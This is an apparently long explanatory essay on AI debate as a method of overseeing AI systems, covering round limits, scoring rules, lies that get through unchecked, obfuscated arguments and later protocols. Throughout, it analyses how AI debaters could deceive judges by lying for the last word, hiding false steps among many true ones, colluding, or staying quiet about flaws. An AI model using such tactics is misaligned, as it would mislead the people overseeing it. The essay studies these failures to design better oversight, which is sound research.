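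When asked which of the honest player's steps is wrong, the opponent says that it doesn't know. It says that the flaw might lie deep inside a huge argument, but that its own argument shows there must be one. It then asks the honest player to find the flaw in 2 + 3 = 6. If the debate moves there, the opponent can defend 2 + 3 = 6 with 2 + 4 = 7, then 2 + 4 = 7 with 2 + 5 = 8, and so on. Every sum is too high by one, and the judge can't check any of them. An honest debater may sometimes have to give the same excuse, since some false arguments are too large for anyone to find the flaw.

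Shah responded by proposing that each player be required to attack the other's argument, as in the 2019 rules, where a player who raises no objection in effect accepts what the other said. Demski replied that those rules let the dishonest debater choose which disputed objection to pursue, so it could still steer the debate into its own endless argument. Shah then suggested exploring both players' arguments in parallel, which would take about twice the work. That would resolve this example, because the honest player's argument ends in steps that the judge can check.

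The honest player can ask how long the opponent's argument is. But as Demski noted, if nobody knows how long the debate will last, the opponent can name a number so large that the debate never reaches the contradiction. If everyone knows that five rounds remain, the judge can refuse to credit an argument that needs more than five. Random stopping would remove this defence, which is a second reason to prefer Christiano's fixed depth.

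### How the number of rounds affects accuracy

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied the number of rounds in a simple mathematical model. A long list of features, each a number from 0 to 1, describes the world. The answer to the question is also a number from 0 to 1 and depends on some of the features. Both debaters know all the features, while the judge knows only how likely each possible world is. The debaters give their answers and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, so a debate of N rounds reveals 2N features. The judge updates its beliefs by the rules of probability but doesn't account for the debaters choosing what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

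If the answer depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough for the truth to win, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone. With one more relevant feature, the guarantee disappears, and the error can be as large as possible. Suppose the question is whether N + 1 features all equal 1, when each could have been any number from 0 to 1. They do all equal 1, but the judge gives this a probability of 0 until it has seen all of them. The honest debater can reveal only N, and the other reveals irrelevant features. The judge falls back on its prior belief about the missing feature, so its estimate stays at 0 when the truth is 1. If each feature had instead been independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, seeing N features equal to 1 would have raised the judge's estimate to one half.

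Kovařík and Carey got an average error of one half from a different question, whether the number of ones among N + 1 coin-toss features is odd or even. As long as one feature is hidden, the judge has no idea which it is. The best answer for both debaters is then one half, which is never the truth but is a fair report of what the debate can establish. The judge is in a similar position to the one left choosing between 19 and 20.

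The result is worse if the judge expects nearly all the features to be 0 but they are all 1. Each newly revealed 1 flips the judge's answer, and each time the judge is confident that no more 1s are coming, so whoever speaks last wins. The paper therefore suggests checking whether speaking order strongly affects the debaters' scores. If it does, the debate is probably not tracking the truth.

A dishonest debater can also use up the rounds with distractions. In another of the paper's examples, it reveals an unlikely problem with the true answer, and the judge's estimate drops to zero. An equally unlikely fix exists, but the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal it. The dishonest debater can repeat this with other problems, or choose one that takes several turns to explain away. So even if a debate has enough rounds for the honest argument, it may not have enough to answer the distractions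 as well.

Ending a debate early is less risky when the pieces of evidence are independent. Each piece then shifts the judge's belief by a fixed amount on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds in favour), and the order of speaking doesn't matter. Each debater does best to use its strongest evidence, and if it presents the strongest first, its remaining evidence can be no stronger than what it has just shown. For example, suppose at most 20 features matter, the debaters have revealed 16, and neither side's latest piece shifted the log-odds by more than 0.1. The other four can shift them by at most 0.4 in total. If the judge now puts the probability at 50%, the full evidence would put it between about 40% and 60%.

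The error also shrinks gradually if each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature and each feature in the list can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before. If the answers in different worlds differ by at most 1, the error after N rounds is at most 1/2 to the power of √N, with √N rounded down to a whole number. That limit is 1/16 after sixteen rounds and about 0.001 after a hundred. Being one round short can therefore ruin a debate or only make its answer less precise, depending on how the question is structured.

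The model's debaters can't make a high-level claim, such as the sum of half a list, and then have to defend it, which is what makes Christiano's challenges effective. Revealing 1,024 numbers one at a time would take 1,024 rounds to guarantee the right total, whereas nine challenges are enough when the debaters state partial sums. Kovařík and Carey thought such claims were probably critical to the success of debate. Their round counts are therefore too high for Christiano's game, but accuracy can still drop suddenly in his game when the debate is too short. Stopping the number-adding debate one challenge early cut the honest debater's chance of winning from 100% to 50%.

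### How much the judge has to read

A longer debate doesn't have to mean much more work for the judge. *Debate is efficient with your time* counts the bits a judge must read from the question and the transcript. It compares two ways of arguing about a circuit, a network of simple logical operations called gates, whose output answers the question. In one, the debaters trace a path from the output back to a single input. One debater points to a wire that supposedly carries a 0, and the other to a wire that supposedly carries a 1. The judge reads the whole path, so the number of bits is at most the circuit's depth plus one.

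The other way is cross-examination. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's output and its two inputs, which total log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. For a circuit with 1,024 levels and about a million gates, tracing a path takes up to 1,025 bits and cross-examination takes 23.

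The same trick works on the judge's procedure for deciding a debate. Alice writes out every step of the procedure, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. The paper gives a figure of around 20 lookups for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. But by its own formula, the number depends on the size of the judge's procedure. If the number of gates is the square of the input length, the judge needs 43 lookups, which is still very few. The judge can't do much better, because when the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, even a judge who picks lookups at random and may be wrong a third of the time needs at least 17.

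These figures don't include how much the debaters have to write. In the circuit example, Alice writes about a million gate values, and the judge reads only 23 bits. The paper also shows that a debate in which the judge reads ℓ bits never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds, but for 20 bits that limit is about a million rounds. The paper assumes that everyone knows the length of the debate from the start and that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

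Cross-examination can also expose an argument that is circular or never ends. The debate team member who answered Demski suggested that each debater commit to its whole argument before the other responds. The opponent can then go straight to the weakest claim, however deep it is, or to a part of the argument that is circular or has no end, instead of running out of rounds before reaching it. But the opponent has to find the flaw first, possibly among a million claims, and the team member warned that debaters with realistic computing power probably couldn't do this for very large arguments.

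## Whether challenging a false justification pays

An opponent that spots a false sub-claim can challenge it, concede, argue about something else, or lie in response, and it will learn to do whichever scores best. The scoring therefore has to reward attacks on false statements but not attacks on true ones.

### The last word

Suppose the judge picks a winner at the end, and one debater has run out of honest arguments. It will lose if it concedes, but if it can think of a convincing false reply, it might win, because the debate may stop before the opponent answers.

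This chance can be large. If every argument has a convincing reply, true or not, each new statement changes the judge's mind and whoever speaks last wins. When neither side knows who will speak last, the debater in the wrong wins about half the time by refusing to give up. Extra rounds don't help the honest debater here, since each one also gives the other side another turn.

Scoring each statement as it is made can still reward lying, even though a debater that keeps lying can keep losing points. In the discussion under *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski considered a rule by which every convincing reply takes one point from the other debater. Under this rule, a debater that makes a convincing false reply gains a point and loses it again if the opponent refutes the reply. The liar breaks even at worst, and comes out ahead whenever the debate ends before the refutation or the opponent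 misses the flaw.

### Demski's scoring

Demski's essay therefore proposes a heavier penalty. After each turn, the judge evaluates the new statement as if nobody could defeat it. A debater who gives a convincing defeater of the previous argument gains 1 point, and the other debater loses 2. Conceding or giving an unconvincing reply earns 0. The scores add up over the debate, which has some chance of stopping after each turn.

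In Demski's example, someone has found $100 and asks what to do with it. The first AI system recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends donuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the second system gets +1 and the first gets −2. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The judge agrees, so the first system gets +1 and the second gets −2. The second system then concedes, and both finish on −1.

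The size of the penalty determines when lying scores more than conceding. Let L be the number of points a debater loses when the opponent defeats its statement, and let r be the chance that this happens to a false but convincing reply. The reply scores 1 − L·r on average and conceding scores 0, so lying scores more whenever r is below 1/L. With L = 1, this is true unless refutation is certain, while with L = 2 it is true only if the opponent refutes the lie less than half the time.

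If a debate has a 10% chance of stopping after each turn and the opponent refutes every lie it has a turn to answer, r is 0.9. With L = 1, a false reply is then worth 0.1 points, and a debater that lies again after every refutation can expect about 0.53 points in total. With L = 2, a false reply is worth −0.8 points, and the debater does better to concede. But if the opponent finds the refutation only half the time, r falls to 0.45 and a false reply is worth 0.1 points even with L = 2.

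The proposal's main weakness is that the same formula applies to honest replies. A true refutation also earns 1 point and loses L if the other side finds a convincing but dishonest answer to it. The penalty separates honest from dishonest replies only if opponents defeat true replies less than 1/L of the time and false replies more than 1/L of the time.

A penalty of L = 2 deters false replies but not true ones if opponents defeat 30% of true replies and 80% of false ones. If they defeat 30% and 40%, debaters gain on average from both kinds of reply, and if they defeat 60% and 80%, debaters lose on average from both. A penalty of 3 would fix the first problem and a penalty of 1.5 the second, but a trainer would have to know the rates to choose the penalty, and the rates differ from one lie to the next.

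In Demski's own calculation, a true refutation can fail to convince the judge. Calling out a lie is then worthwhile if the refutation is more than twice as likely to convince the judge as a dishonest answer to that refutation. For this to hold across all arguments, the easiest lie must be twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation. Demski called this "sketchy math", and the condition looks very demanding.

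It is somewhat less demanding if most debaters are already honest. When lying is hard and few debaters try it, an honest debater has little reason to fear a dishonest answer, so it challenges more freely, which makes lying even riskier. The same process can also run in reverse, because lying is safe when lies are hard to refute and most opponents don't try.

### What Demski and Shah conceded

Shah doubted that debate needed the new scoring. When the judge picks a single winner, a losing debater may well keep defending its argument, but that doesn't mean it wins. If some honest arguments have no convincing reply, the honest debater will eventually reach one. Shah also pointed out that a debater is tempted to argue dishonestly only against an honest opponent, since it can answer a liar with true counterarguments.

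Demski came to accept that zero-sum scoring has an honest equilibrium in which the first debater tells the truth and the second concedes. But this equilibrium is very weak if every argument has a convincing reply. The second debater then expects a tie whether it concedes or starts an endless exchange of lies, so it has no particular reason to be honest. A debater that lies only when it would otherwise have to concede does as well as an honest one against perfect opponents, and better against opponents that sometimes miss a lie.

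Shah's objection to the −2/+1 rule was more damaging. Suppose the first debater opens with a lie. The second knows an honest defeater but expects the first to answer it with a convincing falsehood, which would leave the second with a score of 1 − 2 = −1. So the second debater concedes, and the lie goes unchallenged. Under zero-sum scoring, the second debater would still have offered the defeater.

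Demski replied, "You're right, that's really bad," and accepted that a dishonest answer must have less than a 50% chance of success in every case. Demski hoped that if both debaters were already honest enough, the first might avoid giving such an answer for fear of yet another refutation. Shah asked why anyone could assume that much honesty, and Demski had no reason to offer.

In Shah's worst case, every honest argument also has a convincing defeater, and no scoring rule can single out honesty. Shah expected that either the first debater would say something and the second would concede, or both would keep answering until the debate stopped. Demski's penalty pushes debaters towards the first result and zero-sum scoring pushes them towards the second, but neither result depends much on the truth.

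Demski agreed and added a note to the essay conceding that it gives little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. Demski now relied on a weaker assumption, that convincing lies may exist for every occasion but are harder to find during training than honest replies. Shah accepted that one could argue from this that debate produces honest debaters in practice.

But the weaker assumption also removes most of the reason for the −2/+1 rule. If convincing lies are hard to find, a dishonest debater can't keep producing them, and the last-word problem mostly goes away without a special penalty. Demski drew this conclusion too, and became somewhat less confident in debate as a whole, because the case for it now depended on facts about training that would be hard to establish. On a different point, Shah withdrew the claim that Demski's assumptions imply that every correct answer has a tree of sub-claims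 a person can check.

### The case for opposed rewards

Vojtěch Kovařík had already argued that the debaters' rewards must be strictly opposed, in a passage that *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes in full. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if a confused judge declares a draw, but may do better to keep quiet if both debaters lose when the judge is confused.

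Suppose a debater has an even chance of winning if it doesn't mention a flaw in its opponent's justification. Pointing out the flaw confuses the judge 10% of the time, and otherwise gives the debater a 55% chance of winning. A debater that points out the flaw therefore wins 49.5% of debates and loses 40.5%. If confusion counts as a draw, this is clearly better than winning half and losing half. If confusion counts as a loss for both sides, pointing out the flaw lowers the debater's chance of winning from 50% to 49.5%, so the debater does better to stay silent and the judge never hears about the flaw.

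Kovařík argued that whenever debaters' rewards are not fully opposed, they weigh exposing a flaw against their combined reward. Demski's rule has this problem because each successful refutation lowers the pair's combined score by one point. In the kitten example, both systems would have finished on 0 or better if neither had objected to the other.

Demski found the criticism relevant and said that if convincing lies are always available, the game resembles a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by harming the other but both would do better if neither did. A debater can resign to stop its losses, and has good reason to do so early if it doubts its opponent's honesty. But honest debaters also concede as soon as they can under this rule. It is therefore hard to tell from a short debate whether the debaters are honest or just cautious, and they get little practice at refuting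 lies.

A member of OpenAI's debate team raised the related worry that debaters with a shared interest may collude. Demski thought this treated training too much like a negotiation between people. If training rewards each statement only for its immediate results, and attacking gets better results, training should produce debaters that attack. A model that had developed its own goals during training would be an exception, but Demski regarded that as a separate problem.

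Opposed rewards don't have to be all-or-nothing. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on training debaters, describes rewards based on the judge's confidence. If the judge is 75% confident in debater A's answer, A gets a small positive reward and B a small negative one. A challenge that lowers the judge's confidence to 70% improves B's reward even though A still wins. Debaters are also supposed to back up factual claims with evidence, such as a scientific paper or code the judge can run, so B often has something specific to attack.

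Kosoy suggested a similar rule in Demski's July 2020 thread. The judge gives each answer a probability of being correct, and each debater receives its own answer's probability minus the other's. Two debaters that give the same true answer both get 0, so neither has to lie even though their rewards are opposed. Demski objected that identical answers provide no training signal. The usual fix is to award ties to the first debater, but if the first has already given the best answer, the second can do no better than tell a plausible lie.

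Graded rewards also make it worthwhile to challenge overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano describe a dishonest debater who claims that an event is 99.99% likely when the honest figure is 98%. If the judge picks the better prediction after learning the outcome, the overconfident debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score each probability by how strongly the evidence favours one debater over the other. On a natural-log scale, the honest debater loses about 0.02 points when the event happens and gains about 5.3 when it doesn't, for an average gain of about 0.09.

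Demski's debaters lose points as soon as the judge finds a reply convincing, so a true statement can incur the penalty as easily as a false one. Christiano's planned penalty for untenable claims would come only after a debate about the disputed point. If enough rounds remain and the judge gets that point right, even a large penalty poses little risk to an honest debater. This arrangement looks better, though Christiano gave no figures for it in the thread.

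### When a failed challenge loses the debate

Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, a challenge starts a new round whose winner wins the whole debate, so challenging can be a large gamble. Barnes and colleagues noticed that this affects the two sides differently. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from any objection that has a better than 10% chance of succeeding. The honest debater should challenge that objection only if doing so gives it a better chance of winning than conceding the objection would.

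Suppose an honest debater has a 90% chance of winning when its lying opponent raises a false objection. Conceding the objection would lower that chance to 85%, but spending a round disputing it would lower it to 80%, because the point is hard to explain. The honest debater therefore does best by conceding an objection it knows is false. The opponent's chance of winning rises from 10% to 15%, and the judge, who is instructed to treat conceded objections as probably valid, now believes another falsehood.

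So the debater with the stronger case has more to lose from a dispute and more reason to avoid one. Barnes and colleagues gave this as one reason their instructions to judges about concessions were probably wrong.

The later rule that deducts points from a debater for choosing the next topic puts much less at stake. If the deduction is 0.05 points and exposing a lie earns a full point, an attempt raises the debater's expected score whenever it has more than a 5% chance of success. The deduction still discourages challenges when a debater doesn't yet know whether there is anything to expose.

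### Why some lies survive

An inspection game, in which one player decides whether to cheat and another decides whether to check, shows the effect of such costs. The game is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A debater either tells the truth or lies. Its opponent can check the claim, which lowers the opponent's payoff by c, and challenge it if it is false. The opponent gains g by catching a lie rather than letting it pass. The liar gains b if the lie gets through and has a net loss of L if it is caught. Demski's rule, which gives a liar one point and then takes two if the lie is caught, corresponds to b = 1 and L = 1.

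If c is smaller than g, the two players can't settle on fixed choices. When the debater never lies, checking is a waste and the opponent stops. Once the opponent stops, lying pays. Once the debater always lies, checking pays again, and then lying doesn't. The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each player chooses at random, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing:

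- If the debater lies at rate x, a check earns the opponent g·x − c on average. This equals the zero it gets for not checking when x = c/g.
- If the opponent checks at rate y, a lie earns the debater b(1 − y) − L·y. This equals the zero it gets for telling the truth when y = b/(b + L).

With c = 0.1 and everything else equal to 1, the debater lies 10% of the time and the opponent checks half its claims, so 5% of all claims are lies that get through. Changing the penalty or the cost gives the following rates:

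| Change | Claims that are lies | Claims checked | Lies that get through, as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| L raised to 3 | 10% | 25% | 7.5% |
| c halved to 0.05 | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Opposed rewards, L = 1 | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Opposed rewards, L = 3 | 2.5% | 25% | 1.9% |

Raising the penalty for lying without changing the opponent's rewards lets more lies go unchecked. The debater lies as often as before, because the lying rate depends only on what the opponent gains and loses by checking, but fewer checks are now enough to keep the debater from lying more. Under opposed rewards, the opponent gains whatever the liar loses and loses whatever the liar gains, so catching a lie is worth b + L to the opponent. A higher penalty then gives the opponent more reason to check, and lying becomes rarer. This supports Kovařík's conclusion by a different argument.

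Christiano's prediction that debaters will eventually have to be honest is only approximately right in this game. Lies become rare as checking takes less effort, but they disappear only if it takes no effort. It is a separate question whether training would settle at these rates or keep cycling around them.

### The same problem in outsourced computation

Designers of blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together, have studied this incentive as the "verifier's dilemma". Repeating a large calculation on every computer uses a lot of computing power, so some systems have one outside computer do it. *Game of Coding* (2026) describes this approach, called optimistic verification, in which the result stands unless someone disputes it.

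A dispute proceeds much like the number-adding debate. The outside computer commits to its intermediate results as well as its answer, and the two sides look for the first point where they disagree. If a calculation has four stages, they can compare results after the second stage to find which half contains the error. One more comparison leaves a single stage, which the blockchain can check with little computation.

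This way, settling a dispute takes little computation, but somebody still has to repeat the calculation to find out whether there is anything to dispute. *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) raised this problem for Ethereum, a blockchain that lets users pay others to solve computational puzzles. Ethereum's rules require every miner, a computer that maintains the ledger for payment, to check every transaction. Some solutions take a long time to check, so a miner's operator who cares only about income has reason to skip those checks, and incorrect results can get through.

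*opML* (2024), a proposal for running machine-learning models with this kind of verification, analyses a game between a submitter of results and a validator who checks them. As in the inspection game, there is no equilibrium in fixed choices. In equilibrium, the submitter cheats and the validator checks at random, but the system needs at least one honest validator to check every result.

Other work finds the same difficulty in optimistic rollups, which process a blockchain's transactions elsewhere and accept the results unless someone objects. *Proof of Diligence* (2024) notes that the basic design rewards those who post correct results but may give verifiers too little reason to check them. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) applies a strict standard, under which a system is secure only if the intended behaviour is the only equilibrium in which no player randomises.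 The rollups it models fail this test even with one player in each role.

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), which is about proving that someone really trained a model, argues that paying verifiers for each cheat they catch doesn't fix its basic mechanism as long as the reward has an upper limit. The inspection game suggests why. Its lying rate is c/g, where c is the cost of checking and g is the reward, so raising the reward makes lying rarer but never eliminates it.

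These results apply to debate only in part. A blockchain verifier usually faces a submitter who is probably honest, so most of its checks find nothing. In OpenAI's 2019 experiments, one debater always defended a wrong answer, and the honest debater knew there was a flaw to look for. The dishonest debater had to look for flaws too, because otherwise it was likely to lose. A debater that is a copy of its opponent may recognise many lies without extra work, which would make c very small.

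The dilemma is more serious where both debaters may honestly agree, as Demski wanted, because an opponent that rarely encounters lies has little reason to check for them. Trainers could plant false claims to give it a reason. With c = 0.1 and g = 1, planting them in slightly more than 10% of debates would make checking worthwhile even if the debater never chose to lie. If the opponent then always checked, the debater would have no reason to start lying.

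All these figures are for checks that always find the lie. If a check finds the lie only with probability d, a debater gains on average by lying whenever d is below b/(b + L), even if its opponent checks every claim. When b and L are both 1, an opponent that misses more than half the lies it checks for can't deter lying, even if checking takes no effort.

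## Flaws that the opponent cannot find

An opponent with enough rounds left and a good reason to challenge still has to know which sub-claim to challenge. This is easy in a dispute about a sum, because a debater that can add can check each half of the list. But in experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could locate the flaw. They called these obfuscated arguments and reported in 2020 that they had no fix for them.

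### One false step among a thousand

One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody has a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime and supports this with two sub-claims: it has no factor below some number X, and it has no factor above X. The honest debater knows from the test that at least one of these is false, but not which. If it could always tell which part of a range contained a factor, it could factor the number by halving the range about a thousand times.

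The judge would accept the flaw at once if somebody produced a factor. This case can meet every condition of Christiano's argument except the need for an opponent who can find the false sub-claim.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, since the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is hard and that failing to find a factor therefore proves little. They were more worried that they seemed able to build obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had studied. To build one, a debater picks a sub-claim that would support the answer, sounds like something an honest debater would say, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that sub-claim in the same way.

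A version in formal logic shows why this works. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, "if A, then F" is false. If A is false, then "A" is the false assertion, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. The debater can defend each assertion with two more, built from new statements B and C. Exactly one of the resulting four is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, each 99.9% likely to be true, although the conclusion they support is false.

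An opponent that challenges one of the 1,024 claims at random will nearly always pick a true one. Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, it then deserves to lose the round and therefore the debate. So training could teach the opponent not to challenge such arguments, which is the opposite of what Christiano predicted.

Even a capable, honest debater can fail to find the flaw in an argument. An expert may know an answer through concepts and intuitions from long experience, while any argument that a layperson could follow is long and structured quite differently. The expert can then sense that the conclusion is wrong, but this intuition doesn't help locate the flaw in the layperson's version of the argument.

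### Why the judge can't simply distrust large arguments

If the judge accepts "there must be a mistake somewhere" as an objection, the honest debater can object to a flawed argument without finding the flaw, but a dishonest debater can object to a correct argument in the same way. In the factoring example, the honest debater offers a proof that the test for primes is reliable, and the dishonest debater replies that one step must be wrong, though it can't tell which.

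Checking steps gives the judge little evidence of whether an argument is honest or obfuscated, because almost all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct too. If one step in 1,024 is false, a judge who checks 100 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding it. Slight uncertainty about each step also makes the whole argument doubtful. If each step has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all 1,024 are right is only 36%.

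The honest arguments in the physics experiments were also long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano show two that each had about 30 parts with less than half of the argument written out. At the bottom of the arguments, the debaters' answers differed by at most a few percentage points, such as nearly 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

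One reader suggested a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but pointed out that the evidence might be an expert's feeling that a certain approach makes physics problems messy, which is hard to defend step by step to a layperson.

A judge who distrusts every large argument therefore avoids being misled by obfuscation but learns nothing from large arguments that are sound. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw whenever the conclusion is false, either because the argument is small enough or because its conclusion stays true unless many parts fail. Later researchers have developed both options.

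### Writing the whole argument out

Another reader had proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in language the judge understands, so that each can quote contradictory or unsupported passages from the other's. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) formalizes this approach in a set of theorems.

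The simplest version works like the cross-examination of a circuit. Alice writes out her whole procedure, and the judge checks only the step that Bob disputes. The debate is "doubly efficient" because it limits the debaters' work as well as the judge's. If the procedure has T steps, the honest debater needs computing time that grows only as T log T, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

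Under these rules, Alice can't hide a flaw in an obfuscated argument. She can't just assert that a number has no factor below X. She has to show the work in steps that Bob can check one by one, and for RSA-2048, trying every possible factor would take too long to be feasible.

Brown-Cohen et al. also allow for disagreement between people. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because it has a clear methodological flaw. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the study has this flaw, say 75%. If Bob disputes this figure, the organisers ask human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

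The guarantee is weaker in this version. The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, though repeating the debate can raise that rate. The guarantee also requires that the final answer not depend too heavily on small shifts in human judgement. If shifting every judgement by one percentage point can shift the final answer by K points, the number of ratings needed grows with K². Even for K = 1, the constants in the published proof require millions of ratings of the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible, but "a constant number of judgements" may still be a large number.

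The larger drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that the debater must be able to write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later illustrated this with a debater, Alice, that submits a large change to a piece of software. Alice would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate was supposed to avoid this by following one short path through a huge argument. Doubly-efficient debate restores the opponent's ability to find the flaw, but it excludes arguments too large to write out, which were the ones that made debate look so powerful in 2018.

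### Asking the opponent for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the short path but changes who has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into sub-claims as before. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. The debate runs as follows:

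1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question. Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes, and Alice earns a small reward in proportion to the probability he gave to her answer.
2. Alice breaks the current claim into a few sub-claims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. If Bob's new probabilities don't fit the one he gave for the current claim, Alice earns the difference, provided she predicted the direction of his error. If she predicted the wrong direction, she loses the difference.
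4. Alice picks one sub-claim, and it becomes the current claim.
5. At the last level, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes also rise from round to round, so that catching Bob late outweighs anything Alice lost earlier.

Suppose Alice obfuscates with ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the sub-claim is true and she gains 0.1, and one time out of ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's 90% is the best available estimate when neither debater can find the flaw.

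But an honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. A breakdown into sub-claims is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. An honest Alice who can answer all her sub-claims and has a ρ-stable argument at each of d levels earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.

Without stability, Bob can spread doubt in the same way against a true argument. Suppose Alice makes a correct claim that follows from 100 true sub-claims, all of them essential. Bob says the claim is certainly false because exactly one sub-claim is wrong, and he gives each a 1% chance of being the wrong one. His probabilities are consistent. When Alice picks a sub-claim and the judge confirms it, Bob is off by only one percentage point. With the stakes set for ρ = 4 and one level of sub-claims, Bob avoids losing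 1/16 of a point at the start by lying and loses 1/100 of a point at the end.

So a correct argument of this kind loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules provide no way to distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and they describe stability as a condition for debate to be useful, not for it to be safe. Barnes praised the technical work in a comment under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a shorter account by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), but wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples. The problem in 2020 had been to distinguish honest large arguments from obfuscated ones, and a judge could always stay safe by ignoring both. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of how serious obfuscated arguments are.

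The protocol improves on ignoring large arguments, since it lets stable ones through. How much this helps depends on how often stable arguments exist. Brown-Cohen and Irving expect them where a claim rests on many independent pieces of evidence, but they also ask whether a human judge can tell that the pieces are independent.

The protocol also assumes that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. One commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the debaters are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that she can navigate but Bob can't defend against. In that case, the main danger is an ordinary hidden lie rather than obfuscation.

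Finally, Bob's work grows quickly with the number of sub-claims in each step. For q sub-claims, the bound on the size of his strategy includes the factor 2^(3q), because he may need a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. That factor is about 33,000 for five sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and a ninety-digit number for 99.

### Challenging at random

Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen found an error in the first version's main theorem, which came from the way it defined stability, and repaired it. In October 2026, together with Brown-Cohen, they published a protocol for the same class of stable arguments that is simpler and has a stronger guarantee. Li and colleagues give it these rules:

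1. Alice answers the question.
2. She breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. If an agreed rule, such as a majority vote, doesn't turn those answers into her claim, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the sub-claims. If the result is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using odds that come out of the same calculation, and the debate moves to that sub-claim.
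5. After d levels, the judge decides whether Alice's answer to the last sub-claim is right. If it is, she wins.

In the earlier example, a claim needs the support of at least 50 of 99 published papers. Alice says that 66 of them, two thirds, are correct and support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Without reading any of the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly better than one in four, of choosing one she is wrong about.

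If Alice instead says 50, Bob may have only a one in fifty chance of picking a false entry. The difference grows when the papers rest on further evidence and the debate has to go down several levels. The last column of this table assumes three levels with the same proportions at each.

| Papers said to support the claim | False entries if the claim is false | Chance that one random pick is false | Chance over three levels |
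|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | at least 50 | at least 51% | at least 1 in 8 |
| 66 | at least 17 | at least 26% | at least 1 in 59 |
| 55 | at least 6 | at least 11% | at least 1 in 770 |
| 50 | at least 1 | at least 2% | at least 1 in 125,000 |

The sensitivity limit rules out the lower rows. With ρ = 4, Alice needs at least 66 of the 99 papers.

Fractional block sensitivity, the measure of sensitivity used here, also works for rules other than majority votes. Suppose a treatment is justified if the diagnosis is right and at least two of three trials support it, and Alice says that all four sub-claims are true. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight, keeping the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The diagnosis gets 1, because an error there is enough to overturn the conclusion, and each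 trial gets ½, because it takes errors in two of them. The sensitivity is the sum of the weights, 2.5.

Bob then picks each sub-claim in proportion to its weight, so he picks the diagnosis 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time. He has the same 40% chance of picking a wrong sub-claim whether the diagnosis is wrong or two of the trials are, so Alice gains nothing by putting the error in one place rather than another.

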